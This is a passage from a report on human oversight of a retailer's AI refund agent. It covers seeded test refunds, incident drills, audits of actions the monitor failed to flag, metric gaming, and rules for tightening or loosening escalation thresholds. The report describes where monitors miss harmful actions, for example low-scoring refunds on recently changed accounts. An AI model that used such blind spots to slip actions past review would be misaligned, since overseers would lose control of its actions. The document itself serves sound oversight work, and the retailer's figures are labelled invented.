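At the retailer, software would create a refund request with an invented order, customer and chat, and place it among the 48 or so requests that reviewers see each day. If a reviewer refuses it, the software records a catch. If the reviewer approves it, ordinary code removes it before it reaches the payment processor, records a miss and tells the reviewer. The fake refund should name a card belonging to the retailer, so the money comes back if the code fails. The tests should switch off during a real incident.

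Airports have long used this method. Their X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener responds, or fails to, the machine reveals that it was a test and stores the result. This gives managers a catch rate for each screener, which real bombs are too rare to provide.

A good catch rate on such images measures only one step of the work. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had carried fake weapons and explosives past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports had been using the inserted images for years. The images test a person looking at a screen, whereas the investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including physical searches of passengers. The retailer's fake refunds would similarly test its reviewers, but they would provide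 no information about actions that never reach the queue.

As noted earlier, known targets mainly help people find similar ones. If every fake refund has the wrong card number, reviewers will learn to check card numbers. The retailer should rotate the type of fake, using wrong customers, inflated amounts, repeated refunds and emails that would send data outside the company, and should draw new fakes from recent near misses.

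A small drill gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 fake refunds, the catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, which is too wide to rank individual reviewers or tell a good month from a bad one.

Staff should know that the retailer runs seeded tests, though not when. If managers use the results to discipline people, reviewers will refuse anything slightly unusual, and customers will wait for money they are owed.

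### Exercises so far

The first US government exercise with companies on AI security incidents took place in June 2024, at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. HSToday's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that it lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies. They worked through a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI system and practised sharing information. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, a second exercise tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the playbook in January 2025.

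Both exercises were about cooperation between organisations. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, written from an industry viewpoint, describes the trust built between companies and government as valuable. Such trust is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't show that anyone could stop an agent faster. The playbook also addresses a different problem. Its working definition, shared with Nelson's *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers AI as the victim or target of an incident, so it doesn't cover an agent that pays the wrong Maria Lopez.

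In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play that doesn't need an attacker. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting deepfakes, just as officials are using it to judge a video with serious geopolitical consequences. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) justifies practising such cases with an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which were unintentional. Those incidents predate today's agents, and news reports are an uneven sample, so the percentage may be different now.

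Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, so Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment that states what to do with the system in the meantime. A drill is a good way to test this plan. The retailer could end the live part by asking who would issue refunds for the next two weeks if the agent stayed off.

RAND, an American research institute, has run a much larger scenario four times. In the exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue agent or someone else. Many thought an effective response might be almost impossible if a rogue agent was responsible, and they stressed the need to prepare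 a detailed plan beforehand.

The retailer's problem is easier because its first step can be the same whatever the cause. Withdrawing the agent's access to payments works against both a thief and a faulty lookup tool. A drill can test this by leaving the cause uncertain until the agent has stopped.

AI companies now run similar exercises. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and others were planning for an AI that damages critical infrastructure. OpenAI said its teams work through a range of scenarios, according to the same report. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop also discussed tabletop exercises on agent failures, according to ExecutiveGov, and MeriTalk reports that NIST's planned community of organisations may use exercises to find gaps. This is mostly discussion, and little of it concerns the ordinary mistakes an agent makes in a retailer's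 back office.

### Whether drills improve performance

Much of the evidence on drills comes from public health, where it is plentiful but weak. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* puts American spending on health security since 2002 at well over $20 billion, yet finds little systematic data for comparing the funded programmes. Large emergencies are rare, so researchers can seldom check whether people who practised did better. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews research from 2013 to 2024 to find ways to improve exercises, rather than to establish whether they work.

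Many studies rely on participants' assessments of their own abilities. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, drew lessons from 31 exercises, partly from participants' self-evaluations. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review, includes an American programme in which participants' average rating of their own skills rose from 2.2 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. The average was 4.3 at a later follow-up, but only 59 of the 120 people responded. Another programme in the review gave a knowledge test, and the average score rose from 72 to 94. Test scores are better evidence than self-ratings, but people who know a procedure may still struggle to carry it out during a real incident in the middle of the night.

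*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that countries that had taken part in regional exercises credited them with improving their response to the 2009 flu pandemic, but countries that exercise regularly may also be better organised in other ways. Participants gave the exercises their lowest ratings for identifying key gaps, even though finding gaps is one of the main reasons to hold a drill.

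Simulated phishing offers far stronger evidence, and the results are discouraging. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital group over eight months in 2023. Each employee received about one fake phishing email a month, from a set of up to ten. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw only an error message. Training lowered the average failure rate by only about 2 percentage points.

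Most people never received the lesson, because only about 10% clicked in a typical campaign. Over half of those who received it left the page within 10 seconds, and fewer than 24% completed it. People who finished an interactive version were 19% less likely to click next time, but perhaps more careful employees were more likely to finish.

The control group mattered because some of the emails fooled 1% or 2% of employees and others fooled 30%. An organisation that sent a difficult email in January and an easy one in June could report a large improvement even if nobody had learned anything. The retailer could make the same mistake if its second drill were easier than its first.

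Other large studies broadly agree. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), which followed 14,000 employees, found that voluntary training after a click on a phishing email didn't work, but that employees' reports helped their organisation detect phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that the benefit came from the regular reminder of the threat, and that employees seldom read the training.

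The wording of feedback may still make a difference. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at an American university. Employees who clicked in one campaign clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people, but clicking and then being shown a lesson seemed to raise the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The effect largely disappeared when the lesson page urged people to report suspicious emails. So a reviewer who misses a fake refund should probably get one short instruction, such as "compare the card with the original payment and send any mismatch to the fraud team", rather than a course.

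I think escalation drills can still be useful despite the phishing results. A phishing test tries to change how one person reads an email, and it leaves the email system as it was. A drill can also reveal a broken button or a forgotten key, and fixing those helps even if nobody who took part remembers the lesson. The results do count against relying on seeded tests to train reviewers, and such tests are better used for measurement.

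Planned failures at software companies support the case for finding and fixing faults. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down some of the company's live servers at random, which pushes its engineers to build services that survive the loss. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart part of the cloud that Netflix uses. Netflix's *A State of Xen* (2014) reports that 218 of its more than 2,700 live database servers restarted and 22 of those failed to come back, but the company had no downtime. This was a real emergency with a measurable result, which the health studies mostly lack. However, it is one company's account of one weekend, and nobody knows how Netflix would have done without the practice. The restart also tested automatic recovery more than human decision-making.

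Security leaders' confidence may not match how well teams perform in exercises. Disaster Recovery Journal's *Nearly 80% of Security Leaders Report High Confidence in Their AI Defenses* reports that 78% of security leaders were highly confident in their defences, while scores in realistic exercises were as low as 30%. Each full simulation raised a team's score by about 3 to 5 percentage points, with the largest gains in the early rounds. These are a vendor's figures, and a team may improve at the vendor's simulations without improving as much at real incidents.

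Before each drill, the retailer can have every player write down how long they expect the team to take to stop the agent. If they guess 5 minutes and take 28, they learn that they were overconfident, which a satisfaction survey would not have shown. To find out whether drills help, the retailer could train two of its four shifts, then give all four the same unannounced test a month later and compare their times. The other two shifts could be trained after the test. Four shifts are too few to prove much, but the comparison would be better evidence than asking the trained shifts whether they feel prepared.

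## Measuring missed and needless escalations and adjusting the threshold

Drills measure how staff respond to an alert, but not whether the right actions raise alerts. When a reviewer looks at a refund the monitor has flagged, the retailer learns whether it needed a person. But nobody looks at the refunds the monitor lets through, so the retailer may never find out that one was harmful.

A low number of escalations is therefore ambiguous. Suppose alerts at the retailer fall from 50 a day to 20. The agent may be making fewer mistakes, or an update may have caused the monitor to miss most of them.

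### How often deployed agents hand over

Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* (2026) reports that AI agents passed 32% of customer service chats to people, a rate that held steady as the number of chats grew. The figures cover February 2025 to April 2026 and include only businesses that used Salesforce's own agent software and had agents running every month, so businesses that tried agents and gave up are missing.

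Salesforce also reports that agents solved 7 out of 10 chats without human help. That is close to the 68% of chats that agents did not hand over, so "solved" may only mean that no person took over. If so, a customer who gave up in frustration would count as a success. Repeat contacts would be a better test of whether the issue was solved. In the Alibaba experiment, where people handled most chats, Wang and colleagues found that 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days.

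Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index Second Edition* treats the steady rate as proof that agents can take on more work without making service worse. But a company can hand over the wrong chats at a steady rate. Here are two invented companies, each with 300 chats in every 1,000 that need a person:

| Out of 1,000 chats | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed a person and got one | 290 | 120 |
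| Got a person without needing one | 30 | 200 |
| Needed a person and didn't get one | 10 | 180 |
| Handover rate | 32% | 32% |

The rate also depends on what the company counts. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a live test of a new version of a customer assistant, with about 1,300 users in each group. Replies that sent a user to a person after a request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and replies that offered a person fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. Actual handovers barely changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%. The paper presents this as evidence that the new version isn't under-escalating. This is some reassurance, but the new version could still be handing over different users at a similar rate.

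### Auditing the actions nobody flagged

To estimate how many harmful actions go unflagged, somebody has to look at some of the unflagged actions. The simplest audit takes 300 of them at random, which is two and a half hours of work at 30 seconds each. Suppose the auditor finds nothing wrong. If a share r of the unflagged actions is harmful, the chance that a sample of n contains none is

(1 − r)ⁿ

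Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest plausible value of r, which is roughly 3/n. For a sample of 300, this upper limit is about 1%.

This 1% limit is almost useless to the retailer, because 1% of 10,000 actions is 100 harmful actions a day, ten times as many as its agent attempts. If the monitor missed all 10 harmful actions, the true rate would be 0.1%, and a random sample of 300 would still contain none of them 74% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires a clean sample of 3,000, which takes 25 hours of work.

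The retailer can learn more from those 25 hours by looking harder where harm is likelier:

1. List every action in the month that the monitor did not flag, using the payment processor's ledger as well as the agent's log.
2. Split the list into groups by risk. The high-risk group might contain refunds to a new card, refunds on accounts that changed recently, and actions that scored just below the threshold.
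3. Have software pick actions at random within each group, taking a larger share of the riskier ones.
4. Have an auditor judge each action without knowing which group it came from.
5. Multiply the harmful actions found in each group by the number of actions that each reviewed one represents, then add up the results.

Here is one month's audit, with invented figures:

| Group | Unflagged actions | Reviewed | Harmful actions found | Each reviewed action represents | Estimated misses | Upper limit (95%) |
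| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | 6,000 | 1,000 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 71 |
| Everything else | 292,500 | 2,000 | 0 | 146 | 0 | 438 |
| Total | 298,500 | 3,000 | 6 | | 36 | About 510 |

Without the weights, 6 harmful actions in a sample of 3,000 would give a rate of 0.2%, or about 600 misses a month. That estimate would be too high because risky actions make up a far larger share of the sample than of the agent's normal work.

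The best estimate is 36 misses, but there could be several hundred, nearly all of them in the group that looked safe. A plain random sample of 3,000 would have lowered the upper limit to about 300 if it contained no harmful actions. But it would probably have contained at most one, so the retailer would have learned little about what its monitor misses. If the agent and the monitor stay the same, the retailer can also combine results from several months. If six months of audits find no harmful action in the larger group, its upper limit falls from 438 a month to 73.

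How much targeted sampling helps depends on how well the risk groups and scores predict errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested a version that splits cases into groups and samples more of the doubtful-looking ones within each group. On images of handwritten digits, where the software was wrong 1% of the time, 100 checks gave as precise an estimate as about 900 random ones. The gain was much smaller on other data. On breast cancer records, sampling by the software's own score alone did slightly worse than random sampling, because the score was a poor guide to the errors. The retailer should therefore not rely only on the monitor's score to choose what to audit, since the actions the monitor fails to detect may have very low scores.

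An auditor who sees thousands of harmless actions will also miss some harmful ones. The retailer can measure this by mixing in past actions it knows were harmful and counting how many the auditor recognises. If the auditor recognises 80% of them, the estimate of 36 becomes 45.

### Five measures and how people can game them

As with near-miss counts, people may improve these numbers without improving the work once a bonus or workload depends on them. These five are worth keeping, provided that the retailer reads them together:

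| Measure | Definition | How people can game it | What would reveal this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needless escalations | Share of escalations that did not need a person | Raise the threshold until only obvious cases remain | A rise in estimated misses |
| Estimated misses | Harmful actions that went unflagged, according to the audit | Audit safe-looking actions, or define harm narrowly | Customer complaints about actions that the audit passed |
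| Reviewer reversals | Share of reviewers' decisions that a second reviewer or later evidence overturns | Agree with colleagues out of politeness | A recheck by someone who can't see the first decision |
| Alerts per reviewer | Alerts that each reviewer receives in a shift | Bundle many actions into one alert, or approve the overflow automatically | A count of actions as well as alerts |
| Time to decision | Time from the alert to the reviewer's decision | Approve without reading | More reversals and more missed seeded tests |

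Pay can have the same effect without a formal target. At Alibaba, workers earned the same for a chat suited to the AI agent whether they or the agent finished it. Taking over therefore used their time without earning them anything extra, however much it helped the customer.

The count of needless escalations depends on who judges them. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), an agent reviewed 467 readings from patients monitored at home. It rated 105 of them (22.5%) as more urgent than most of the human judges did, and 38 (8.1%) as less urgent. Two doctors then re-examined the 17 readings where the agent's rating was furthest above the judges'. One doctor disagreed with the agent on only two and the other on one, and they considered the rest justified or debatable. In some cases, the agent had detected a decline over several days that no single reading revealed.

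The doctors rechecked only the cases in which the agent seemed too cautious. Rechecking the 38 underrated readings might have changed that figure too. The retailer should recheck some escalations that reviewers called needless and some that they called necessary, and keep "debatable" as a separate answer. Otherwise, anyone who wants a lower figure can count the doubtful cases in the other category.

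*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests measuring how many deliberately flawed proposals people override in decisions that AI companies reserve for them. It is harder for people to improve that figure by working faster or approving more.

### Trauma triage as a precedent

Ambulance crews face a similar trade-off when they decide whether to take an injured patient to a specialist trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. Doctors call it undertriage when a severely injured patient goes to an ordinary hospital, and overtriage when a patient with lesser injuries goes to a trauma centre.

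American trauma systems aim for at most 5% undertriage but accept up to 35% overtriage, according to *National Guideline for the Field Triage of Injured Patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022). They tolerate more overtriage because undertriage does much more harm. In one major study, severely injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres were 25% less likely to die within a year than those treated at ordinary hospitals. A needless referral mostly wastes scarce resources.

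Few systems come close to the 5% target. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found 14% to 34% undertriage and 12% to 31% overtriage. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) used 11 years of Ontario records and found that 63.5% of severely injured patients went first to a hospital that wasn't a trauma centre. Some of those patients probably made their own way to hospital, and about a tenth of the province's population lives too far from a trauma centre.

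The triage rules themselves also fall short. *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* (Fuller, Baird and colleagues, 2026) applied 22 sets of rules to English ambulance records. The most sensitive set identified 72% of the patients who needed a trauma centre and wrongly selected 24% of the others. Only 54 of the 1,733 patients in the study's random sample had serious injuries, so it added 874 serious cases from a national register and used weights to correct for them where necessary. The retailer could similarly add cases from customer complaints and payment disputes to its random audit.

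The rules miss some groups of severely injured patients much more often than others. *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines* found that the American rules caught 87.4% of severely injured children but only 51.8% of severely injured older adults. The retailer should likewise estimate misses separately for different groups, such as new and long-standing customers.

Critics of the 5% target argue that it costs too much for what it achieves. Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022), in *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, modelled the choice for England, where health officials usually pay £20,000 to £30,000 for an extra year of healthy life. Within that range, the best-value triage rules sent at least 10% of severely injured patients to local hospitals first. Which rules were best depended on how much officials would pay,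 just as the retailer's threshold depends on the cost of a harmful action. The best rules caught only 28.4% of severe injuries when the limit was near £20,000, and 87.5% when it was near £30,000.

A target also needs a stated denominator. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team activation criteria in Sweden* reported 50 severely injured patients who did not get a full trauma team. They were 53.8% of all severely injured patients, but only 4.8% of patients who did not get a full team. By the second calculation, a system that missed more than half of its severe cases would meet a 5% target. After the criteria changed, the first figure fell to 49.4% and the second rose to 7.1%, though both changes could be due to chance.

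The retailer can use the reasoning that the two kinds of error do unequal harm, but not the percentages, because harmful refunds are much rarer than severe injuries among ambulance patients. About 3% of patients in the English study needed a trauma centre. At that rate, a system that exactly met both American targets would make about 12 needless referrals for each severe case it caught. At the retailer, where one action in 1,000 is harmful, a system that met the same targets would send reviewers about 3,500 harmless actions a day, or 368 for each harmful action it caught.

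A closer comparison is a Norwegian hospital where only 95 of 30,444 patients had severe injuries. *Undertriage of major trauma patients at a university hospital* reports that the hospital called out its trauma team 369 times in 2013. Of those call-outs, 284 (77%) were for patients without severe injuries, yet the hospital did not call the team for 10 of the 95 patients with severe injuries.

Hospitals are also more likely to discover their misses. The American College of Surgeons' *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to review every death from injury and their rates of overtriage and undertriage, and to tell ambulance services how accurate their triage was. A severe injury usually becomes obvious within days, but a customer who receives $180 by mistake may never mention it. Agents can also repeat an error thousands of times before anyone notices.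 But the retailer can hold a refund for an hour while somebody checks it, whereas an ambulance crew can't make a bleeding patient wait.

### Who may change a threshold, and when

An organisation should write down the balance it wants between missed and needless escalations before it sets a threshold. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether the threshold is wrong. *‘Endless variation on a theme’*, a review of trauma triage rules, found no stated intended balance in any of the rules it examined.

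The refunds supervisor on shift should be able to tighten a threshold at once, as with pausing the agent. Loosening one needs more care. The head of customer service may propose it, but that person benefits from shorter queues, so the manager who answers for losses should decide. Someone who reports to neither of them should run the audit.

The retailer already has good evidence about what would happen if it raised the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. Only actions that score between the two would no longer be reviewed, and reviewers have been examining all of them, so the retailer can count how many were harmful. To judge a lower threshold, it has to rely on the audit, because nobody has looked at most of the actions below 0.80.

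The manager might approve a looser threshold if:

- the upper limit on the share of harmful actions in the affected range, as well as the best estimate, is below the level at which review pays for itself
- none of the harmful actions in that range could have caused a serious loss
- a 30-day trial, with conditions for stopping it that the manager has set beforehand, turns up no surprises.

A fall in alerts or a run of quiet weeks isn't enough.

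Some events should restore the last stricter threshold immediately:

- **A new model.** Models differ widely in when they ask for help, and the monitor may not recognise a new model's mistakes. Earlier audits no longer count.
- **A new tool or permission.** An agent that can suddenly issue gift cards can do harm that no earlier sample could have contained.
- **A serious near miss.** The retailer might set this at a potential loss above $1,000.
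- **A fault in the monitor.** The retailer can't trust the scores until somebody has found the cause.

If anyone can tighten a threshold but loosening one takes months, thresholds will become stricter over time, and reviewers will receive more alerts than they can read. Emergency tightening should therefore expire after 30 days unless the evidence supports keeping it.

A temporary loosening of the threshold also needs an end date. During the Covid-19 pandemic, several British ambulance services changed their triage rules to keep trauma centres from being overwhelmed, and kept them afterwards. *‘Endless variation on a theme’* takes this as a sign that the new rules worked well enough, but the services might also have kept them because nobody checked whether they did.

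The effect of a change can also wear off. When Ontario introduced new triage criteria in 2015, undertriage immediately fell by about 15%, then rose by 2.4% a year over the next five years. Tillmann and colleagues suggest that crews may have returned to old habits as time passed since their training, and they recommend regular feedback. American trauma centres must review their clinical guidelines at least every three years, but a deployer whose supplier releases several models a year needs to check its thresholds much more often.

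### One full adjustment for the refund agent

The figures here are invented. In September, the monitor flags 1,500 actions that score above 0.80, and 240 of them are harmful. The audit finds the six harmful actions in the table above, which suggests the monitor missed about 36 that month. The retailer counts a harmful action as 100 times as costly as a review, so reviewing actions is worthwhile if more than about 1% of them are harmful.

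Five of the six misses are refunds to customers whose email address or card had changed in the previous day, with scores between 0.60 and 0.80. The audit reviewed 50 of the month's 300 unflagged refunds of this kind. Five misses in 50 is 10%, or about 30 harmful refunds a month. Even the low end of the 95% range, about 3%, is above the 1% limit. The supervisor lowers the threshold to 0.60 for these refunds the same day. Because the retailer chose this group after seeing the five cases, the pattern could partly be luck, and October's data will provide a better test.

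Meanwhile, the head of customer service asks to raise the general threshold to 0.85. In September, 600 alerts scored between 0.80 and 0.85, and three were harmful. The rate is 0.5%, but its upper limit is 1.3%, so the manager refuses. In October, reviewers find two more among another 600. The combined rate is 0.4%, with an upper limit of 0.9%, and all five cases were small. The manager approves a trial for November.

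During the trial, the software lets a random half of these actions go ahead and sends the other half to reviewers. 300 actions go ahead, and an auditor checks each one within a day. The trial saves no work and is too small to measure the rate precisely, but it could reveal an unexpected problem, such as thieves learning which refunds now get through. The manager will stop the trial if five of the 300 are harmful or if any single loss could have exceeded $1,000. The auditor finds one duplicate refund of $90, and the manager makes the change permanent for as long as the model and tools stay the same.

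The stricter rule for recently changed accounts produced 280 extra alerts in October, 24 of them harmful. With both changes in place, a typical month looks like this:

| | September | After both changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alerts | 1,500 | 1,180 |
| Harmful actions among them | 240 | About 260 |
| Needless alerts | 84% | 78% |
| Estimated misses | 36 | About 15 |

Reviewers now get fewer alerts and see more of the harmful actions, because the retailer moved their attention to a riskier group of actions instead of changing one threshold for everything. Three monthly audits have found nothing harmful among the lower-risk actions, but the number of misses is still uncertain, with an upper limit of about 146 a month.

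In December, the supplier replaces the model. The retailer returns the general threshold to 0.80 the same morning, keeps the stricter rule for changed accounts, and starts a new audit.
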